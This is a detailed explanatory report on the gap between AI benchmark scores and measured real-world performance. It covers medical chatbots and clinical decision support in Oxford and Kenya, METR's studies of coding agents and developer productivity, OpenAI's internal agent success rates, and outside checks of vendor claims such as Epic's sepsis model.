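Scores depend heavily on the choice of cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0% overall on the original HealthBench, 0% on its Hard subset, and 88.7% on its Consensus subset, whose criteria at least two physicians had validated. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI favoured cases that were difficult for its own models, so a score of 60% does not mean that a model fails 40% of doctors' everyday requests.

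Developers now report these tests in system cards and launch tables, but the figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's and Anthropic's graders gave Claude Fable 5 different scores on HealthBench Professional, and LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists a self-reported 66.0%, higher than both. LLM Reference's *HealthBench* gives GPT-5.6's best result on the original test as 57.0% after an adjustment for answer length and 55.6% before it. Both are below the 59.8% that OpenAI reported for o3, a much older model. GPT-5.6 probably knows at least as much medicine as o3, so its lower scores may be due to shorter replies that meet fewer criteria or to a change in OpenAI's grading.

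OpenAI also uses the tests to compare its models with doctors, and claims that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, physicians reviewed 6,924 conversations with it and rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results*, 2026). Both results concern the quality of a written reply, but a patient at home also has to describe the symptoms first and decide what to do afterwards.

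### The Oxford trial

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomized trial of chatbots as medical assistants for the public, which had appeared as a preprint in 2025. The lead author was Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 1,298 people chosen to represent UK adults.

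The study used ten medical scenarios written by doctors, including one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and one about a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to an emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members used whatever sources they normally would, such as a search engine.

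Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the main results:

| | Relevant condition identified | Right next step chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. They identified conditions 60 points less accurately than the models did alone. Choosing the right next step matters more for safety, and the models were already weak at that on their own. Even if every user had followed the models' advice perfectly, more than four in ten would have taken the wrong next step.

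The participants were acting out illnesses they did not have. Unlike real patients, they had a doctor's description to work from, but they could not check where it hurt or how the pain was changing. The trial could therefore overstate or understate how well patients would do. The models it tested are also long out of date.

### Where the answers got lost

The researchers read the transcripts of 30 conversations to see what had gone wrong. Participants often left out important details or gave wrong ones because they did not know what information the model needed. The models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information, and small changes in wording could change their advice. In an example from AAP's *Not a real doctor*, two men asked about symptoms of a brain bleed, and one was told to seek help immediately while the other was told to rest in a quiet room.

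Even good advice did not always help users. The models often mixed right and wrong suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. Some users misunderstood or ignored the advice, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) estimates from the trial's data how much accuracy was lost at each stage. It starts with the benchmark result for identifying conditions and makes the test more realistic in steps.

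| What was tested | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with a doctor's full description | 95% | |
| Model, with one message in a user's own words | 83% | 12 |
| Model, in a conversation with a user | 64% | 19 |
| User's final answer | 34% | 30 |

They attribute the first two losses, 31 points in all, to *task assumptions* about whether the conversations in a benchmark resemble real ones. Researchers can test these by collecting real messages and conversations. The last 30 points come from *outcome assumptions* about what happens after the model answers. Scoring the model's answer as the final decision assumes that people will adopt it, and testing that requires studying what people do with the answer.

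The models suggested a correct answer in 64% of conversations, but users gave one in only 34%, so nearly half of the correct suggestions never became final answers. A better benchmark could have revealed the earlier 31-point drop in accuracy, but not this further 30-point drop between the models' suggestions and the users' answers.

The split is approximate because changing the order of the first two steps could change how much each contributes. The 30 points are the remainder, so they include any error in the earlier estimates. The calculation also covers only the naming of conditions. A correct answer about an imaginary patient is a substitute for a real patient's recovery, and inferring one from the other could require further assumptions.

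### Simulated patients and guided interviews

Testing a chatbot is cheaper when software plays the patient. The Oxford team compared its results with simulated interactions and concluded that the simulations failed to predict the problems real users had. A plausible reason is that simulated patients describe symptoms more fully and accept advice more readily than people do. Developers therefore can't assume that adding a simulated user to a benchmark makes it realistic.

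Changing the chatbot is more promising. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google study in which 13,917 people reported their own symptoms through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. Google randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of an assistant. In the basic version, users led the conversation, as they do with most chatbots. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

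The interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the basic one. It made no significant difference whether they used standard questions from medical training or chose their own. But in the Oxford trial, the models did worse in conversation than with a single message from the user. The studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that a longer conversation helps when the model's questions are well chosen.

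This addresses the task assumptions but not the outcome assumptions. Google counted an answer as correct if the diagnosis a participant later reported was among the assistant's top five. It did not measure whether participants picked the right one from the list or sought the right care. Only 1,228 people (9%) reported a diagnosis. The assistant also beat clinicians who read the same transcripts, but those clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone.

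In October 2026, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* tested the same idea for people about to see a doctor. Google Health App users in the United States received either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two assistants that guided them through their preparation. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient, and about equally safe. Users of the guided assistants more often felt prepared. The survey came right after the conversation, so it could not measure whether the visits went better.

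### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool works inside the electronic medical record. When an officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red pop-up warns of a possible danger. The officer must acknowledge it before continuing, but still makes every decision.

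*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large study, which ran in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The reported total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

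In relative terms, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits and one treatment error in every 13.9. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the raters saw only the records and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who gave the right advice but didn't record it could be rated lower than one who wrote it down. The raters also agreed with one another only moderately more often than chance would predict, though random disagreement is more likely to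 hide a real difference than to create one.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%).

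OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this could have biased the results, but a company's evaluation of its own model needs independent replication.

### A second trial, with patients' outcomes

The repeat trial began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult 2.0, which still used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

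The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 94 of 4,654 patients in the control group (2.0%) and 102 of 4,693 in the AI group (2.2%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

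The adjusted result favours AI even though the AI group had more failures. The uneven spread of the groups across clinics could explain this. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics with many AI patients, the raw totals would hide a benefit. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, but this figure does not show that the raw count was higher in the AI group.

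Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. This supports the first study's main finding, and OpenAI did not choose these raters. However, the trial found no difference in several kinds of care, including the correct use of antibiotics and the treatment of high blood pressure.

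The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. If AI reduced failures by 16%, the same proportion by which diagnostic errors fell in the first study, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.68%. With the trial's allowance for differences between clinicians, a study would need about 83,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Even this may be too few, because many patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

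The control group may also have benefited from earlier use of AI Consult. If the new random assignment ignored the old one, about half of the control officers could have just spent up to 11 weeks with the tool. In the first study, clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. If that learning lasted, it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The trial is therefore good evidence that AI Consult improved recorded decisions, but weak evidence about whether patients recovered better. The earlier Penda study found fewer errors in the notes, and the trial does not support the claim on The Cognitive Revolution's page that this study showed a "statistically significant improvement in outcomes for patients".

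### Why the results differed

GPT-4o's HealthBench score was the same for both uses, so it could not have predicted that they would turn out differently. Raman and colleagues propose a *BenchmarkCard* to make such differences visible. The benchmark's makers complete one part of the card once, stating how they built and scored the benchmark. A buyer then adds whether each of the benchmark's assumptions holds in the planned use.

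The table condenses their card for the benchmark in the Oxford trial. The last column applies the same questions to AI Consult, which they did not assess.

| Question | Type of assumption | Benchmark | Public with a chatbot | Clinicians with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who describes the case? | Task | Experienced doctors | **Fails:** users describe it themselves | **Mostly holds:** trained clinicians do |
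| Is the information complete? | Task | Yes | **Partly holds:** users may omit or misreport details | **Partly holds:** alerts point out some gaps |
| Is there a conversation? | Task | No, a single prompt | **Fails:** users exchange several messages | **Mostly holds:** the software sends the record |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | **Fails:** the user decides | **Fails:** the clinician decides |
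| What counts as success? | Outcome | The model's answer is correct | **Fails:** the user must also adopt it | **Fails:** the patient must also benefit |

AI Consult avoided much of the task problem because a clinical officer knows which symptoms to record, can examine the patient, and doesn't have to think of a question for the model. Clinicians are also better able than the public to recognize a bad suggestion.

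Clinicians still ignored many good alerts. In the second trial, experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%.

The way Penda introduced the tool probably mattered too. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. In the first month of the new version, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then began coaching clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 12.7%. The coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also made the software faster and improved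 its alerts during the first month.

The two projects also measured different things. The Oxford team scored people's final answers, while the clearest gains in Kenya were in physicians' ratings of clinical notes. Nobody has shown that either use of GPT-4o made patients healthier.

Raman and colleagues describe another case in which a favourable intermediate measure was misleading. In a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers preferred their notes after using a language model, which also led them to rethink their tests and diagnoses. But they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

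### Testing the assumptions in a clinic

BenchmarkCards are still only a proposal, and Raman and colleagues worked out the size of the gaps for only one trial. Even so, their suggested order of work is useful: reading the card, testing the task assumptions on a small amount of local data, and then running trials for the outcome assumptions that matter most.

A clinic network considering a tool like AI Consult could begin with what Penda calls shadow mode, in which the software runs on real records and stores its advice without showing it to clinicians. Local doctors could rate a few hundred of the stored alerts before anyone relies on them. Shadow mode would also show whether a newer model is fast enough. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is hard to act on if it arrives after the clinician has explained the treatment, however well the model scores on HealthBench.

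The network could then switch the tool on for a random half of its clinicians and count how many red alerts they leave unresolved. Measuring the effect on patients would take longer, but a large network could do it. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, and 46% of its visits met the conditions for the first study. If each visit counted as a separate patient, Penda could reach Mateen's figure of 139,000 patients in about nine months. The model cost only four cents per patient in the second trial, so most of the expense would be following up patients.

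## Coding agents: test scores against measured work

Studies of programmers have found a gap between what is easy to score and what an employer is paying for, similar to the gap between clinical notes and patients' health in Kenya. Launch posts report how many benchmark tasks a model's code passed, but a manager who buys a coding agent usually wants developers to finish good work sooner.

Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

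- **Tests passed** is the share of tasks on which an agent's code gets through an automated grader, as on SWE-bench.
- **Work accepted** is the share on which the people responsible for a project would take the code as it stands.
- **Time saved** is how much sooner a developer finishes a task, after counting the time spent on instructing the agent and fixing its mistakes.

An agent can write code that passes the tests but that developers would not want to maintain. It can also write acceptable code but need so much instruction and correction that the developer would have finished sooner without it.

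### Patches that passed the tests but not the review

In March 2026 the evaluation group METR published a study comparing benchmark test results with maintainers' decisions to accept or reject code. Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project. METR (2026) recruited four of them from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches in the study, but not which ones.

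As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged (added to their code) years before. They accepted only 68%, so their verdicts depend partly on taste. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's code on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. On average, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score after the adjustment and 35 points below before it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their code on about 33% after the adjustment and 23% before it.

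The adjustment is approximate. The 68% comes from 47 patches, so it has a standard error of nearly 7 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't include. If maintainers recognized a human patch as code already in the project, they would also have been more likely to accept it, which would make the adjustment too small.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the reported problem, and others solved it but broke other code in the project. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to maintainers because they will have to read and change the code later.

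A higher test score did not always mean more acceptable work. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, compared with 51 for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its code than of the earlier model's. Much of the code behind the additional passes was of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was noticeably better. A buyer who looked only at test scores would have valued the upgrade to Opus 4 more than the upgrade to Sonnet 4.5, although the maintainers' verdicts suggest the opposite.

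METR does not claim that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also prevent many of the style faults. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the AI patches to pass review.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks and found a valid patch on only one task. Audits of SWE-bench Verified have found many more unfair tests, so the models' true acceptance rate across all tasks may be higher. This would not change the share of passing patches that maintainers rejected.

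Given the study's results, managers should budget for code review even when an agent's work passes every test. The amount of review needed depends on the project, since the adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so a company should measure its own rejection rate. It could ask senior developers to review a few dozen patches from the agent and from colleagues, with the names removed. The company needs the colleagues' patches to tell how much of the rejection rate is due to strict reviewers.

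### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR had already measured time saved in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 developers who completed 246 tasks in mature projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

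Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When it was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their own working time, including any changes a reviewer asked for. The trial therefore measured the time needed to produce work that met the project's standards. The effect of AI is:

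S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that took two hours without AI, about the average length in the trial, would have taken roughly 2 hours 23 minutes with it. The simple ratio of average times gave a larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

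The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more on writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was excessive optimism about AI, which could lead developers to use it when it did not help, even though they were free to work without it. The others were the developers' deep knowledge of the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of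 information about unwritten conventions.

Earlier experiments had found that AI saved time. In one from 2023, developers with GitHub Copilot built a simple web server 56% faster, but the task was small, self-contained and of a kind common in training data. Several studies in real workplaces also found that output rose by 14% to 51%, but they measured output in lines of code, commits or pull requests. AI can raise all of these without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code. The slowdown is compatible with large savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

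The 19% figure describes tools that are long outdated, so it is a poor basis for predicting what an agent would do today. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant now. Even after many hours with the tools, their belief differed from the measured result by 39 percentage points. A staff survey reporting that an agent saves a fifth of everyone's time is therefore weak evidence that it saves any time.

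### The follow-up trial and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup.

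METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that were assigned to be done without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

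A trial could miss a large benefit from AI if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 10% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two, an overall saving of 26%. If the developer holds back those two tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analyses the data, starting from an overall speedup of 6% and raising it to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. Even 20% would be far below the multiples that some developers report for themselves.

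Agents also made working time harder to record, because developers ran several at once or did other work while waiting. METR is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. It could also give everyone fixed tasks, though these would be less realistic than the developers' own work. Or it could assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. Developers could then no longer choose tasks around the random assignment, but more of them might refuse to join.

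The choice of tasks matters outside experiments too. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI had increased their speed and how much it had increased the value of what they produced. A developer might use an agent to fix ten trivial bugs very quickly, but without the agent might have left them alone and done something more useful. METR regards such surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions.

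METR's follow-up gives managers some reason to expect a benefit from late-2025 tools, but not an estimate reliable enough for a budget. A company can avoid part of METR's problem by drawing tasks from its existing backlog, so that developers cannot hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand. It would still need to persuade them to do half of those tasks without AI.

### What OpenAI's agents finished on their own

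For agents of late 2026, the most detailed figures from real work come from inside a developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates of success without human intervention:

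| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users).

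OpenAI took the tasks from its researchers' everyday use of agents, so they are more realistic than benchmark tasks. Its earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains the method. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

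A success rate that leaves out uncertain cases can be far from the true rate. Suppose the classifier cannot label 30 out of 100 tasks, and agents succeeded on 46% of the other 70. The true success rate for all 100 could be from 32% to 62%. Unclear outcomes may also be more common on open-ended work, where agents are likely to do worse.

A change in what researchers delegate could also explain part of the rise since March, as OpenAI warned. For example, if 30% of a hypothetical workload is monitoring and the rest is serving code, agents with the success rates above would complete 41% of it. If monitoring grows to 60% of the workload, they would complete 57% without improving at either job. Researchers who learn what agents are good at would tend to shift their requests in this way, which benefits the company but isn't evidence that the model is more capable.

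OpenAI was also measuring its own agents. It ran the classifier and chose which results to publish, and it sells similar agents to customers. Publishing the 25% figure counts in its favour, but outsiders would need a sample of the tasks and the classifier's outputs to check the results.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows for human direction, the claim is consistent with an unaided success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But that rate means agents fail or need help on most tasks of that length. In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour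 tasks.

A success in these figures is closer to accepted work than a passed benchmark test is, because somebody wanted the task done. But a classifier may count a task as complete even if the researcher wanted cleaner code or a better experiment. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for the report criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop".

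The difference between 79% and 25% is more useful to a manager than the 46%. It is a reason to try an agent on one kind of work at a time, and not to assume that success at one will carry over to another. OpenAI's staff also had access to the company's newest models and used them heavily, with a median of $2,400 worth of AI per researcher per day at list prices. A company that plans to spend less may not get the same results.

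### Benchmark estimates and real requests

Some forecasters convert benchmark scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with AI companies' internal figures. At an 80% success rate, the horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

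METR's maintainer study had found a smaller gap in the same direction. At a 50% success rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the benchmark's tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers.

Neither ratio is precise. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short, so METR had to extrapolate to estimate the horizons. Naam compared different sets of tasks, and a researcher's request may be vaguer than a benchmark's instructions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring the latest models is also becoming harder. Still, a manager who reads that a model can do "day-long tasks" should ask who judged those tasks complete.

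### From a success rate to hours saved

An agent that completes 46% of tasks does not save 46% of the time. Suppose a task takes a developer T hours by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and instructing it and checking its work takes d hours. If the developer does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected time is:

d + (1 − p)T

Delegating saves time on average only if d, the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work, is less than pT, the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the developer would take to do the task alone. For a three-hour task and a 46% success rate, the limit is 83 minutes. At 25% it falls to 45 minutes, and at 79% it rises to 2 hours 22 minutes. If instructing and checking take half an hour, the agent with a 46% success rate reduces the average time from 3 hours to about 2 hours 7 minutes, a saving of 29%.

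This calculation holds only if the developer notices every failure. Maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests, so checking has to include reading the code. A missed mistake could take up more time than the agent saved. The formula also gives a failed attempt no value, although it may contain a useful start, and leaves out waiting time, which is right only if the developer has other work to do. The 2025 slowdown fits the same pattern, since developers spent time requesting, checking and cleaning up unreliable suggestions.

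Even when every developer works faster, the company may not finish its projects sooner. Grendel1209 (2026), a LessWrong user who examined the charts in OpenAI's November report, noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that lines of code per contributor had risen steeply along with the use of agents, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. One possible reason is a shortage of computing power, which OpenAI had named in September as a limit on its progress. In an ordinary software firm, the limit might be code review or deciding what to build.

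### Where the gains appeared

OpenAI reported in September that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of its main technical support channels, and that it knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the traffic. Several teams that had held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. These changes, which are visible without a classifier or a survey, suggest that agents had become useful for troubleshooting, where a researcher can often tell quickly whether a fix has worked. They don't show how much time the agents saved.

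The broadest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI had sped up the company's research as a whole. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing data on models, computing power and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

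That estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also measured progress largely by scores on tasks with clear answers. If Anthropic's agents were especially good at improving such scores, this method would overstate how much Anthropic's research had sped up.

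Anthropic's measure is harder to interpret. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to an index that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, and neither figure measures time saved.

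An ordinary software firm does different work from an AI laboratory and usually has a much smaller budget for agents, so it cannot assume that its projects will speed up by a similar factor. A firm that tested and rejected an agent in 2025 still has good reason to test again, because the returning developers in METR's trials went from a measured slowdown to a probable speedup within about a year.

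## Vendors' accuracy claims checked by outsiders: Epic, Pieces and Workado

Buyers often have only the seller's word for how accurate a product is. In three US cases, outsiders examined the seller's claim. Researchers found that a hospital sepsis alarm was much less accurate than its developer had reported. The Texas attorney general challenged the error rate that a company claimed for AI-written patient summaries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, acted against a company that advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate.

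### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

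Epic summarised the model's accuracy as an area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's tests at three sites put the AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

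The best-known external validation came from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The alert caught only 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). It flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis, so 12% of the flags were correct (its positive predictive value).

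For every 1,000 patients, the results were roughly as follows. A table of this kind is called a confusion matrix.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The alert went off for 17% of the patients without sepsis (159 of 934). That rate produces so many false alarms because sepsis is rare, with 14 patients who don't have it for every one who does. If p is the share of patients with the condition, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate:

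Share of alerts that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If half of the patients had sepsis, the same alert would be right 66% of the time. At Michigan's sepsis rate of 6.6%, it is right 12% of the time. For half of the alerts to be right without missing more cases, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 17% to about 2%.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The alert classified 797 of the 1,000 patients correctly, or 80%, but a system that never raised an alarm would classify 934 correctly. Many of the correct alerts were of little use. Of the 22 patients with sepsis whom the alert flagged, all but about five received timely antibiotics anyway. Staff would have to check 38 flagged patients to find each of those five.

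### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic disputed the Michigan study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases by billing codes alone, which record that a patient had sepsis but not the hour it began. The Michigan team also required clinical signs of illness.

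The timing matters because sepsis is easier to recognise late. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the same model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), changing only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
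| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that treatment had begun | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could give a patient a high score because a doctor was already treating the infection. Before doctors acted, it did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.47. That figure may be too low, because the team counted a blood test for lactate as a sign of treatment, and doctors sometimes order that test as part of a standard set. Even so, counting only scores from before treatment lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.47 with no change to the model. A similar choice about timing could explain Epic's higher figure without any mistake in its calculations, although Kamran and colleagues did not re-run Epic's own tests.

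### Epic's second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that uses a different statistical method, addresses the earlier criticisms and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, and this time the outside result was similar. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

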